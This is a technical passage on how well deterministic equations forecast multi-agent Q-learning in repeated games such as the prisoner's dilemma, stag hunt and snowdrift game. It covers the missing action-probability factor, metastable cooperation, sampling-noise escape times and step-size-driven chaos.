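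In the measured map, by contrast, cooperation is high only when γ is large and α is small. In this region the agents play Pavlov, as the theory predicts. When α is large, cooperation gives way to full defection, even though the condition for Pavlov's stability still holds. A large α puts a lot of weight on the latest payoff, so a learner can abandon a good strategy after a few exploratory defections by its partner. The equation for small learning rates misses this effect because it averages out such chance events.

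The map also contains a region where short-sighted agents cooperate at a moderate level if they learn slowly. Pavlov can't explain this cooperation where γ is below 0.2. These agents may be near a resting point like the memoryless one, which would exist at any γ for exploration rates up to 0.59 with these payoffs. Increasing the batch size should eliminate that kind of cooperation, which would be an easy test, but nobody seems to have tried it.

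Near the edges of the high-cooperation region, the two agents earn noticeably different amounts. A calculation that assumes both agents follow the same strategy can't describe such outcomes, even though a forecaster most needs it to work near those edges.

A threshold also depends on what the agents can observe. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid. The threshold for Pavlov under their payoffs is a γ of only about 0.1, and they set γ to 0.9, with α at 0.1 and ε at 0.01. With one neighbour each, the agents defected persistently and cooperated only when they explored.

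These agents could not have learned Pavlov, so this isn't a failure of the theory. Each agent observed how many of its neighbours had cooperated but not what it had done itself, and Pavlov requires both. With a single neighbour, the only strategies that use this information are tit-for-tat and its reverse, and neither is a fixed point. Agents also chose their neighbours at random from those nearby, so the neighbour might have been responding to someone else.

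As the number of neighbours increased, cooperation rose and then declined, peaking at three neighbours on the grid and four in a network with a few highly connected agents. Even at the peak, the average agent scored defection above cooperation in every state. Cooperation came from a minority of agents whose scores had developed differently, and an equation for one representative agent would not capture them.

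## When the equation describes a different algorithm

A forecast can also fail because the equation describes a different learning rule from the one the agents run. The best-documented case is Boltzmann Q-learning, the rule behind most of the exploration thresholds given earlier. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the score of the action the agent just took, while the standard equation assumes that the agent updates every score in every round.

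The equations differ because the ε-greedy one contains the factor x(a), the probability that the agent takes action a, and the standard Boltzmann one doesn't. Goll and colleagues trace the omission to the 2003 paper by Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, which leaves the underlying assumption unstated. Some later authors pointed out the omission, but others, including Leonardos and Piliouras, used the equation without mentioning it. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) still describes the equation as accurately capturing how the agents behave. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) gives an update rule in which every score moves towards its expected payoff. The equation is correct for that rule, but the paper presents the rule as ordinary Q-learning. Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of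 multi-agent learning*, acknowledged confusion about how to interpret such equations.

### Changing the algorithm to fit the equation

Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls identified the mismatch in 2010. They considered the equation's behaviour more desirable than the algorithm's, so they changed the algorithm. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning divides the learning rate by the probability of the action:

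Q(a) ← Q(a) + [α/x(a)] [r + γ max Q − Q(a)]

An action the agent takes 10% of the time gets a tenth as many updates as one it always takes, but each update is ten times as large. The two effects cancel, so every score moves at the same average rate α. Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, credit David Leslie and Edmund Collins with an equivalent rule from 2005.

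In practice the step can't grow without limit as x(a) approaches zero, so Kaisers and Tuyls capped it. The learning rate becomes α × min(c/x(a), 1), where c is a small constant (they call it β). Actions with a probability above c all learn at an average rate of αc. Below c, where the correction matters most, the rule is just ordinary Q-learning, as Abdallah and Kaisers point out.

For example, suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, with α = c = 0.1, γ = 0.8 and T = 1. If both start at 99% cooperation, with scores of 2.3 for cooperation and −2.3 for defection, the score for cooperation initially rises by 0.025 per round and the score for defection by 0.009. The gap widens, so the agents defect even less often and get stuck in cooperation. The standard equation predicts that the score for defection rises faster from the start.

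Abdallah and Kaisers propose repeating each update 1/x(a) times instead. This is close to using a learning rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/x(a)), which never exceeds 1. They tested it on a choice between two actions with payoffs of 1 and −1, holding the agent's policy fixed for 1,000 rounds, and measured how far the scores differed from those of an imaginary learner that updates both actions every round. The error of ordinary Q-learning grew rapidly the further the policy was from an even mix, and raising α didn't fix this. Repeated updates had the smallest error across policies. But the method gives heavy weight to a rare action's latest payoff, so a single misleading payoff can do more damage.

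No adjustment of this kind can make the algorithm and the equation match exactly. If an agent takes an action once in a million rounds, its score for that action stays the same for about a million rounds at a time, however large the eventual step. The standard equation applies only to agents that see what every action would have earned, or that collect large batches of experience before each update. According to Goll and colleagues, Barfuss found good agreement for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones.

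Frequency adjustment can help a designer who wants agents to settle into stable behaviour, but forecasting agents that already run ordinary Q-learning requires a different equation.

### Changing the equation to fit the algorithm

Goll and colleagues left the algorithm alone and put the missing factor back. Their equation moves each score by its expected change in one round:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α x(a) [R(a) + γ max Q − Q(a)]

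Two agents with two actions each have four scores in total, but the standard equation has only two variables, one cooperation probability per agent. Two variables are enough only while each agent's two scores update at the same rate, because the gap between the scores, which sets the policy, then changes independently of their absolute level. When the rates differ, the change in the gap also depends on that level.

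Suppose both agents cooperate 22.7% of the time at T = 1 and γ = 0.8. If each agent's scores are 8.31 for cooperation and 9.54 for defection, the agents are at the fixed point and nothing changes. If the scores are 0 and 1.23, the policy is the same, but both scores are 1.66 below their targets. The agents defect 3.4 times as often as they cooperate, so the defection score rises 3.4 times as fast as the cooperation score, and the agents cooperate less often. The standard equation treats the two cases as identical and predicts no change in either.

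The two equations have the same fixed points, because the bracket is zero for every action at a fixed point and multiplying it by x(a) leaves it zero. A forecaster who only solves for the quantal response equilibria will therefore not notice the error. The error affects the predicted path to equilibrium, the time the agents need to reach it and its stability.

### Two million rounds of cooperation

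Goll and colleagues compared both equations with simulated learners in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, using T = 1 and α = 0.01. The standard equation predicts that the agents reach about 23% cooperation within a few hundred rounds, from any starting policy and at any γ.

The real learners also ended up around 23% at γ = 0, although by different routes, but not at γ = 0.8. In one run at γ = 0.8, the agents started at 50% and 48% cooperation, with scores centred on zero. They soon reached a lopsided state in which one agent almost never cooperated, stayed there until about round 70,000, and then began to oscillate. The run mentioned earlier, in which apparent cooperation broke down after about two million rounds, started at 90% and 70%. After the breakdown, the agents passed through the same lopsided state and then oscillated without stopping.

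These were single runs, and the timing varies between runs. The corrected equation can't predict the exact round in which a particular pair will stop cooperating, but it reproduces the sequence of phases and roughly how long they last.

This happens because an agent's score for an action can stay out of date for a very long time. In the lopsided state, agent 2 almost always defects, so agent 1's scores approach 4 for cooperation and 5 for defection, and agent 1 cooperates about 27% of the time. Against this partner, agent 2's scores should be 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection. The defection score reaches 10.4 quickly because agent 2 updates it almost every round, but the cooperation score lags far behind. If it is at 2, agent 2 cooperates about once in 4,400 rounds, and each time the score rises by only 0.07.

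Mutual cooperation lasts even longer because the scores are further apart. When both agents always cooperate at γ = 0.8, the score for cooperation approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defection would be worth 17, but the agents hardly ever try it, so its score stays close to where it started. The length of such a phase is approximately

T × exp(g/T) / (α d)

where g is the preferred action's lead and d is how far the neglected score is below its target. The exponential explains why a moderate change in the scores can turn a wait of thousands of rounds into one of millions.

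This formula also helps settle a discrepancy in Goll and colleagues' paper. When both agents start at exactly 90% cooperation, the corrected equation keeps them near mutual cooperation for a long time before they move to the fixed point at 23%. A figure caption gives this time as 40 million steps, while the text gives four billion. In the equation, the score for defection stalls at about −0.67 while the score for cooperation approaches 15. With g = 15.67 and d = 17.67, the formula gives 36 million rounds and a fuller calculation gives about 38 million, so the caption is right and the figure in the text is a hundred times too large.

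High starting scores remove these phases. Suppose all scores start near 25, the most an agent could earn at γ = 0.8 by exploiting a cooperator for ever. Every action then turns out worse than its score implies. The score of the action an agent takes more often falls faster, so the agent switches to the other action and keeps both scores fairly up to date. Goll and colleagues saw no metastable cooperation from these starts, although the agents still ended up oscillating. If scores start low, the score of the more frequent action rises faster, so the agent takes that action even more often.

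When cooperation is metastable, whether a forecast of cooperation is right depends on how long the agents will run. "Mutual cooperation" would have been the right prediction for the second run if the system shut down after 100,000 rounds, but badly wrong if it kept learning indefinitely.

### The threshold in the discount factor

The oscillations begin at the supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation described earlier. Goll and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the corrected equation to locate it at γ ≈ 0.75 for T = 1. The fixed point loses stability there without moving, so the standard equation gives no indication of the change.

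A higher γ can make defection's lead over cooperation temporarily grow more. Suppose an agent's partner starts cooperating 10 percentage points more often, so that defecting earns 0.4 more per round than before and cooperating earns 0.3 more. With γ = 0.8, the agent's score for defection eventually rises by 2 and its score for cooperation by 1.9, which increases defection's lead by 0.1. If the agent updated both scores every round, the lead would never grow by more than that. But an agent that cooperates 23% of the time updates its score for defection more often, and if it kept that policy, the lead would temporarily grow by about 0.5. With γ = 0, it would temporarily grow by only about 0.2.

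When its partner becomes more cooperative, an agent therefore overreacts and almost stops cooperating. This lowers the partner's payoffs. The partner's score for defection, which it updates often, drops quickly towards its score for cooperation, so the partner cooperates more. The first agent's scores then rise, with its score for defection again ahead, and the cycle continues. Researchers call this the moving-target problem, because each agent keeps adapting to behaviour that its partner has already abandoned. In the deterministic equation, agents with identical scores avoid the cycle because the fixed point is stable against disturbances that affect both equally, but any difference between the agents grows.

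Above γ ≈ 0.95, the two growing eigenvalues change from a complex pair to real numbers, so the agents' policies move apart directly as they leave the fixed point instead of spiralling outwards. Metastable phases also become extremely long. Goll and colleagues followed two agents that started at 90% cooperation, with γ = 0.97 and scores close to the fixed-point values. The agents stayed at almost full cooperation for longer than any simulation could run. The score for cooperation ends up roughly 37 points ahead, so at T = 1 the agents defect less than once in a quadrillion rounds. This still isn't an equilibrium, since a Boltzmann agent never completely stops exploring.

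The threshold also depends on the temperature. Goll and colleagues examined T = 0.3, 1 and 10. Linearising their equation for small α gives the critical γ at any temperature:

γ = 1 − 4w + (1 + 3w) x/(1 − x)

where x is the probability of cooperation at the fixed point and w is x(1 − x)/T.

| Temperature | Cooperation at the fixed point | Fixed point becomes unstable at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | γ ≈ 0.88 |
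| 0.3 | 3% | γ ≈ 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 10% | γ ≈ 0.45 |
| 1 | 23% | γ ≈ 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 26% | γ ≈ 0.88 |
| 10 | 46% | Never |

Above a temperature of T ≈ 1.4, the fixed point is stable at every γ, because the agents try both actions often enough. At very low temperatures, the agents' choices near the fixed point hardly respond to small changes in the scores, and the critical γ rises towards 1. The agents are most prone to oscillate at moderate temperatures, which experimenters are likely to use.

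The missing factor also affects thresholds for the collapse of cooperation. In the stag hunt that pays 1.5 for mutual defection, the standard equation predicts that the cooperative equilibrium survives until T ≈ 0.363. The corrected equation agrees when γ = 0, but at γ = 0.8 its eigenvalues show that the equilibrium becomes unstable at T ≈ 0.24, where the agents still cooperate 98% of the time. The agents update the score for cooperation almost every round, so it falls as soon as their partners cooperate less, while the score for defection stays high. A small drop in cooperation can therefore cause further drops. This makes the standard threshold unsafe to rely on here. The eigenvalues don't show where the agents go next, so a forecaster would need simulations to find out whether they end in defection.

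It isn't clear how far the results extend to games with states. Goll and colleagues expect similar behaviour when an environment has two states and rarely moves between them. *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (Goll, 2026) reports the same phenomena in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when agents remember one round and score joint actions instead of only their own.

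### The same correction for large populations

In *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022) had already restored the factor x(a) for large populations with γ = 0. They object that the standard equation updates every score in every round and treats agents with the same policy but different scores as identical. The second simplification causes more error in a large population, where agents start with many different scores.

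In their model, each agent is a point on a plane whose axes are its scores for the two actions. The points move as the agents learn, and the model tracks f, the density of agents at each place on the plane:

∂f/∂t + α Σ ∂/∂Q(a) { f x(a) [R(a) − Q(a)] } = 0

where the sum runs over both actions. Physicists call this a continuity equation and use it to describe how a fluid flows without any of it appearing or vanishing. Each agent moves at the speed given by Goll and colleagues' equation with γ = 0. If all the agents start with the same scores, they stay together, and the model reduces to one ordinary differential equation per action.

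Hu and colleagues tested the continuity equation against 100 simulation runs with 1,000 agents each. In one game, agents choose between Mac and Windows computers, and Mac gives the higher payoff once over 20% of agents use it. With about 25% using Mac at the start, the standard equation predicts that its share will grow immediately. In the simulations, the share fell for around 50 rounds before it grew, as the continuity equation had predicted. This was probably because the agents chose Windows about three times as often, so its score rose first even though Mac's payoff was slightly higher. Raising the temperature removed the dip.

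In a second version, the payoffs change after the tenth time step, and from then on Mac has the higher payoff only if at least half of the agents use it. The standard equation predicts that everyone ends up with Mac, but in all 100 runs everyone ended up with Windows. The equation probably overestimates how fast agents switch to Mac, so it predicts that more than half use Mac before the payoffs change. If so, the error in speed is enough to make the predicted outcome wrong, without any instability.

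Hu and colleagues warn that the continuity equation may be inaccurate for populations of only a few dozen agents, or when the distribution of scores isn't smooth. They give a version for two agents but leave its analysis to future work. The equation also has no discount factor, so it can't produce the oscillations that Goll and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma.

Oscillations don't always require a high γ, though. Goll and colleagues expect comparable effects at γ = 0 in games with more agents, such as public goods games. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) studies many agents choosing routes through a network and attributes their lasting cycles to delays in learning. Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026), in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, extend population equations to networks whose states change. When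 α is small, the states settle quickly while the scores move slowly, so the two processes can be treated separately.

### Checking an equation against its algorithm

A few inexpensive tests would have exposed the missing factor years earlier. They apply to any deterministic approximation of a learner that keeps scores.

1. Read the update in the program and work out the expected change in each score. If the program updates only the chosen action, the equation needs the factor x(a). If it uses batches or adjusts the learning rate, the factor changes accordingly.

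2. Run the program from several sets of scores that give the same policy. Sensible extremes are the lowest and the highest payoff divided by 1 − γ. If the average paths differ, no equation in the policies alone can be right. Give the agents slightly different scores in some runs, because identical agents can hide an instability in the equation.

3. Repeat the runs at several values of γ, including 0 and the value that the real system will use. An equation in which γ cancels fails if the outcome changes with γ.

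4. Plot every score as well as the policies. During a metastable phase the policies look constant, and a slow drift in one rarely updated score may be the only warning.

5. Estimate how long the phase could last from T × exp(g/T)/(αd), and run the program for several times that long. If this would take too long, calculate the eigenvalues at the fixed points of the corrected equation, and state the expected length of the phase as part of the forecast.

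## How sampling noise moves agents across a threshold

An equation that fits the algorithm describes only the average update, but random variation around that average can move agents out of the basin of attraction where they started. In a stag hunt, for example, an agent that usually defects may try cooperating a few times, happen to meet a cooperating partner and start to prefer cooperation. Forecasting the behavior of such agents requires estimating how likely these switches are and how long they take.

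Noise matters much less when there is only one attractor. In *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, Galla (2009) simulated two Boltzmann learners with fading memory in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The learners updated their scores after every batch of B rounds. When the memory-loss rate λ and the sensitivity β are both 0.5, the temperature is effectively 1, so the fixed point is again at 23% cooperation. The simulated policies spread around this point with a width proportional to 1/√B. Linearising the update gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points for batches of 10 rounds and 0.14 for batches of 1,000. The deterministic forecast remains accurate because the agents have no other attractor to move to.

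### Drift, noise and escape

Adding a random term to the deterministic equation turns it into a stochastic differential equation:

dQ = (expected change) dt + (size of the noise) dW

The first term is the drift. W is Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely small steps that typically moves a distance of √t in time t. Geng and colleagues derive both terms for ε-greedy Q-learners. In a game without states, a batch of B rounds contains about B x(a) examples of action a. For large batches, the variance of one update is therefore approximately

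α² × (variance of a single temporal-difference error) / [B x(a)]

The noise shrinks as 1/√B, and it is greatest for actions that the agent rarely takes.

For the stag hunt, Geng and colleagues reduce the problem to one variable by assuming self-play, in which a learner faces an independent copy of its current policy. Let z be the score for cooperation minus the score for defection. As long as the preferred action stays the same, z follows

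dz = (m − z) dt + σ √(α/B) dW

with one unit of time equal to 1/α updates. Here m is the average payoff advantage of cooperating against a partner with the same preference, and σ measures how much the sampled payoffs vary. If the agents prefer cooperation, m is positive. If they prefer defection, it is negative.

The result resembles a ball in a landscape with two valleys, separated by a ridge at z = 0. Drift pulls the ball towards the bottom of its valley, at z = m, while noise shakes it. Within one valley, z varies around m in a bell curve with variance ασ²/(2B). The height of this curve at the ridge, relative to its height at the bottom of the valley, is

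exp[−B m² / (α σ²)]

Agents cross the ridge at a rate roughly proportional to this factor, so the average wait is roughly proportional to its inverse. Geng and colleagues get the same exponent from an exact formula for the time to reach the ridge. The learning rate therefore matters, unlike in the continuous-time deterministic equation. Halving the learning rate has the same effect on the exponent as doubling the batch size.

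### Batch size in the stag hunt

Geng and colleagues simulated a stag hunt with α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone. The agents started out defecting. They soon switched to cooperation when batches were small but kept defecting when batches were large.

For these settings, the formulas give m = −0.85 and σ² = 15.25 in the defecting valley, and m = 1.85 and σ² = 1.75 in the cooperative one. The exponent is therefore about 0.47B for leaving defection and 19.6B for leaving cooperation. Part of the difference comes from the noise. Agents in both valleys have few examples of the action they rarely take. The payoff is either 4 or 0 for cooperation and either 2 or 1 for defection, so a small sample misleads defectors about the value of cooperation more than it misleads cooperators about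 the value of defection.

The factor for leaving defection shrinks exponentially with batch size B. It is about 1 in 13,000 for B = 20, and each doubling of the batch squares it, giving about 1 in 170 million for B = 40 and 1 in 29 quadrillion for B = 80. If agents with batches of 20 needed an hour to escape, agents with batches of 40 would need about a year and a half.

These numbers are only rough estimates of the effect's scale, because the formula assumes that every batch contains several examples of both actions. At ε = 0.1, this requires well over 20 rounds per batch, and at such sizes the predicted wait quickly becomes too long to simulate. The switches that Geng and colleagues observed therefore probably happened with smaller batches, where the formula is only approximate.

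If agents run long enough to switch many times in both directions, the difference between the two exponents determines how they divide their time. According to Geng and colleagues, when exploration is rare, cooperation takes up more of the long run if it is risk-dominant. This is correct, but risk dominance is sufficient rather than necessary. The condition in their supplement is weaker, and for a stag hunt it amounts to

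(reward − temptation) / (temptation − punishment) > (punishment − lone payoff) / (reward − lone payoff)

where the lone payoff is what an agent earns by cooperating against a defector. Each side divides the gap between the scores in one valley by the noise there. The table applies the condition to the earlier stag hunt that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

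| Temptation | Gap/noise when cooperating | Gap/noise when defecting | More of the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Cooperation |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither, to a first approximation |
| 2.9 | 0.07 | 0.5 | Defection |

Defection is risk-dominant in all three games. In the game with a temptation of 2, a period of high exploration permanently ended cooperation between Boltzmann learners, yet sampling noise should lead ε-greedy learners towards cooperation. Over very long runs, noise thus creates a new threshold, here at a temptation of 2.5. Larger batches make this threshold sharper because they magnify the difference between the exponents, but they also lengthen the wait before the threshold has any effect.

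Self-play simplifies the escape because both copies change their preference together. If only one of two independent learners starts to prefer cooperation, the drift pushes it back because its partner is still defecting. The drift also pushes back a single agent that starts to prefer defection while its partner cooperates. Switches in both directions are therefore probably slower for independent learners than the formula suggests.

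Geng and colleagues also varied the number of samples indirectly, by placing agents on networks. Agents with fewer connections play fewer games between updates, and cooperation emerged sooner on sparser networks. This fits the theory, but changing the number of connections also changes who interacts with whom.

### How waiting times reveal stability

Escape times grow exponentially with batch size only when the agents are leaving a stable state. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) measured escapes from several kinds of fixed point, including an unstable one in the hawk–dove game, a form of the snowdrift game. Two learners with perfect memory started at this point, an even mix of the two actions. The deterministic equation keeps identical agents there for ever, but in the simulations sampling errors made them differ slightly,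 and the drift then carried one towards always being aggressive and the other towards always yielding. The escape time grew only with the logarithm of the batch size.

They also studied rock–paper–scissors, in which the amount of memory loss determines whether the even mix is stable. A forecaster can use their results and the theory to test any long-lasting pattern.

| Fixed point | Effect of doubling a large batch on the escape time, in updates |
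|---|---|
| Unstable | Adds a fixed amount |
| Neutral (disturbances neither grow nor shrink) | Roughly doubles it |
| Stable | Roughly squares it |

Galla's 2009 paper describes escape times from unstable points as growing faster than the batch size, but these later simulations contradict that. Unlike these escape times, metastable phases caused by rare updates should end after fewer updates when the batch is larger, because a larger batch is more likely to include the neglected action.

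### More cooperation than the deterministic forecast

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) examines whether noise helps agents cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents remember one round and explore ε-greedily. They learn by Expected SARSA, which updates its estimates using the average estimated value of the next action under the agent's current policy. Each agent receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1.5 and the cooperator −0.2 in one version of the game, and 1.25 and −0.25 in the other.

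The authors compared how often agents reach Pavlov, the strategy that returns to cooperation after an accidental defection, under three models of learning.

| Model of learning | Settings | Share of starts that reach Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents switch at once to their best replies | Best case over all parameters | 1.6% |
| Deterministic equation, 250 random starts | γ = 0.99, α and ε below 0.1 | At most 40–50% |
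| Finite batches, 1,000 random starts | γ = 0.99, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1, B = 2,048 or 4,096 | Over 80% |

The improvement may be larger than the table shows, because the finite-batch agents learned at α = 0.3, a rate at which more than half of all starting points lead to always defect under the deterministic equation.

Further runs of two million rounds, with batches of 1,000 to 10,000, often ended with almost all pairs playing Pavlov. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, and one of 0.03 made learning slow. Higher learning rates made learning faster but sometimes reduced cooperation. In one test, agents that updated after every round also ended up cooperating almost always, but they needed about a million rounds, while the batch learners needed about 100,000.

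Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent effect of batch size. This does not necessarily contradict the exponential law, because they compared the agents after a fixed number of rounds, so doubling the batch also halved the number of updates. Noise also allows agents to leave both Pavlov and defection, and a larger batch slows both exits.

Even a batch of 4,096 rounds can be noisy, because some situations are very rare. When both agents prefer defection and ε is 0.1, they both cooperate by accident in only 0.25% of rounds. About ten rounds in a batch therefore follow mutual cooperation, and a given agent cooperates in at least one of those rounds in only about 40% of batches.

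The deterministic equation in this comparison updates every score at every step, but a real agent learns nothing about an action missing from its batch. Some of the extra cooperation may therefore come from uneven updating instead of random errors. Geng and colleagues' deterministic equation includes the chance that each action appears in a batch, so running it from the same starting scores would help separate the two effects.

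Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Pavlov is more stable under noise than the other strategies, because its share kept rising in their simulations while the shares of always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell. The decline of always defect would be weaker evidence on its own, because Bertrand and colleagues proved that optimistic starting scores can lead agents from defection to Pavlov without any sampling noise.

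### Cycles around a single attractor

Agents can also alternate between cooperation and defection without changing basins. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) let two agents choose among three strategies for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. The payoffs per round are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0.1 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat carries a penalty of 0.8 per match because it is more complex. The agents use Boltzmann choice with fading memory, so λ/β again acts as the temperature.

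The amount of memory loss determines which attractors exist. With almost perfect memory, the deterministic equation leads both agents to always defect. Somewhat more memory loss adds a cycle involving all three strategies. With still more memory loss, paths spiral into a stable fixed point where the agents mostly choose tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. With very high memory loss, their choices become almost random. Solving the equilibrium condition for these payoffs shows that the defecting attractor disappears at λ/β ≈ 0.035.

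Galla ran the main simulations at λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, well above this value. The deterministic equation settles at the spiral point, but agents that observed only ten actions between updates kept cycling between cooperation and defection. Sampling errors repeatedly pushed them away from that point, and each time they spiralled back. On average, they stayed near tit-for-tat and rarely defected.

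The size of these cycles is proportional to 1/√B, so a batch four times as large halves them, but it would raise the wait for a switch between basins to roughly its fourth power. Averaging can hide the cycles. The mean of 100 runs followed the deterministic equation closely, presumably because the runs cycled out of step. A forecaster therefore has to look at individual runs, and alternation alone is not evidence that noise is carrying agents across a threshold.

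### When noise helps cooperation and when it ends it

Barfuss and Meylahn treat noise as a way out of defection, but it can also end cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer prove a result that covers both directions for independent ε-greedy Q-learners that remember one round and never stop exploring. If the learning rate is small enough, these agents can eventually move between any two strategy pairs in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy. They can do so because any finite sequence of actions has some chance of occurring, including one that makes a partner appear to follow a different strategy. Where Pavlov is stable, Pavlov and always defect both meet the best-reply condition, so agents can eventually move from either one to the other.

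Which way noise mostly moves the agents depends on how large and how noisy the gaps between their scores are. Meylahn and Schäfer compare only the sizes of the gaps, reasoning that a smaller gap is easier to reverse by chance. Their rule's predictions of whether cooperation dominates have an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

A simple version of this comparison uses the smallest gap under each strategy. In a donation game with rare exploration, this gap equals the cost under always defect, and γ × (benefit − cost) − cost under Pavlov. Pavlov therefore has the larger gap if

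γ > 2 × cost / (benefit − cost)

which is twice the discount factor that it needs to be stable. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, Pavlov is stable for γ above 0.25, but its gap is the larger one only above 0.5. Between these values, noise is more likely to end cooperation than to start it, if the smallest gap is decisive. In Barfuss and Meylahn's two games, the gaps at their main settings are 0.32 and 0.55 under Pavlov, compared with 0.22 and 0.25 under always defect, so the comparison correctly predicts that noise favours cooperation there.

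Comparing the gaps may not be enough, however. In the stag hunt, it amounts to checking which outcome is risk-dominant. With a temptation of 2 and a mutual-defection payoff of 1.5, this comparison predicts defection, but Geng and colleagues' formula, which also accounts for the noise, predicts cooperation. Simulations of that game with moderately small batches could show which rule works better.

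The length of the run matters as well, because an outcome that dominates in the long run may never appear in practice.

| Length of the run | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|
| Much shorter than the waits to leave cooperation and defection | The basin in which the agents start |
| Long enough to leave defection but not cooperation | Noise moves agents to cooperation, where they stay |
| Long enough to leave cooperation but not defection | Noise moves agents to defection, where they stay |
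| Much longer than both waits | Gaps and noise set the share of time in each |

A forecaster can estimate both waits without simulating the full system for its whole lifetime. Across runs that start in one attractor and use different, fairly small batch sizes B, the logarithm of the average wait should rise roughly linearly with B. Extending this line to the real system's batch size gives an estimate of its wait. The other attractor needs its own runs, with α and ε unchanged and batches large enough to contain both actions. If the real system reduces its exploration rate or learning rate during training, the waits will change too, and agents may stay in whichever attractor they occupy when switching becomes too slow.

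## Learning rates too large for the continuous-time equation

Even without sampling noise, agents can miss an equilibrium that the continuous-time equation predicts they will reach. Agents learn in discrete steps, and a large step can carry them past the equilibrium. In the two-action games below, step size alone can cause cycles and chaos, though some larger games are chaotic even in continuous time.

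### One population in a snowdrift game

Suppose a large population plays a snowdrift game, and every agent cooperates with the same probability x. The payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3.3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0.7 for cooperating against a defector. Cooperating earns 0.7 − x more than defecting on average, so agents gain by cooperating when x is below 0.7.

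The agents learn by multiplicative weights, the rule that also goes by the name Hedge. In each round they multiply the probability of each action by exp(α × payoff) and rescale the results to add up to 1. The log-odds of cooperation then change by

ln[x′/(1 − x′)] = ln[x/(1 − x)] − a(x − b)

where x′ is the probability in the next round, b is the mixed equilibrium (here 0.7) and a is the step size. In this game a equals the learning rate α. In general, a = αk, where k is the temptation minus the reward, plus the lone payoff minus the punishment. The snowdrift game in the opening table has k = 3 and b = 1/3.

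In continuous time this rule becomes the replicator dynamics, which converge to the equilibrium b from any mixed start, for any value of a. They can't overshoot because x slows to a stop as it approaches b. The discrete rule can overshoot when a is large. If 60% of the population cooperates, the log-odds are 0.41. With a = 2 they rise to 0.61, which means 65% cooperation. With a = 15 they rise to 1.91, which means 87%, well past b.

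Whether the overshooting dies out depends on the slope of the map at b. If x is above b by a small amount h, the log-odds are too high by h/[b(1 − b)], and the update lowers them by ah. Converting back to probabilities, the new deviation is

h × [1 − a b(1 − b)]

The bracketed factor is the slope of the map at b. Small deviations from b shrink if this slope is between −1 and 1, so b loses stability when a b(1 − b) exceeds 2. For b = 0.7, the threshold is a ≈ 9.5. Iterating the map shows what happens above the threshold.

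| Step size a | Slope at b | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | Settles at 70% without overshooting |
| 7 | −0.47 | Overshoots, then settles at 70% |
| 10 | −1.10 | Alternates between 83% and 57% |
| 11 | −1.31 | Alternates between 90% and 50% |
| 13.3 | −1.79 | Repeats 93%, 38%, 98%, 52% |
| 18 | −2.78 | Repeats 99.96%, 92%, 18% |

The first change is a period-doubling bifurcation, in which a stable fixed point gives way to a stable two-step cycle. The cycle's amplitude starts at zero, so behaviour doesn't jump at the threshold, but the swings widen quickly beyond it. The change is also reversible, unlike the collapse of cooperation in the stag hunt. If a designer lowers the learning rate back below the threshold, the population returns to 70%.

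The two-step cycle doubles to a four-step cycle at a ≈ 12.9. Further doublings follow at shorter and shorter intervals and lead to chaos, interrupted by windows of regular cycles. If b is exactly 1/2, the two-step cycle appears at a = 8 and remains stable at any larger step size, so neither the doublings nor chaos occur.

The exception is easiest to explain when a is very large, so that almost everyone cooperates or almost everyone defects. The log-odds then fall by a(1 − b) after a round of cooperation and rise by ab after a round of defection. These steps cancel only if b = 1/2. With b = 0.7, each rise is more than twice as large as each fall, so strict alternation can't continue.

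### What an observer of a chaotic system would see

The usual mathematical definition of chaos comes from Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A map is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly move apart by more than some fixed distance. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval is chaotic in this sense if it has a three-step cycle, and that it then also has cycles of every other length.

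This makes chaos fairly easy to prove, but the erratic starting points can be so rare that a random start has zero probability of being one. In the snowdrift game in the table's last row, for example, a three-step cycle first appears at a ≈ 17.9, so the map is Li–Yorke chaotic at a = 18. Yet the three-step cycle in the table is stable and almost every start leads to it, so an observer would see play settle into a regular cycle.

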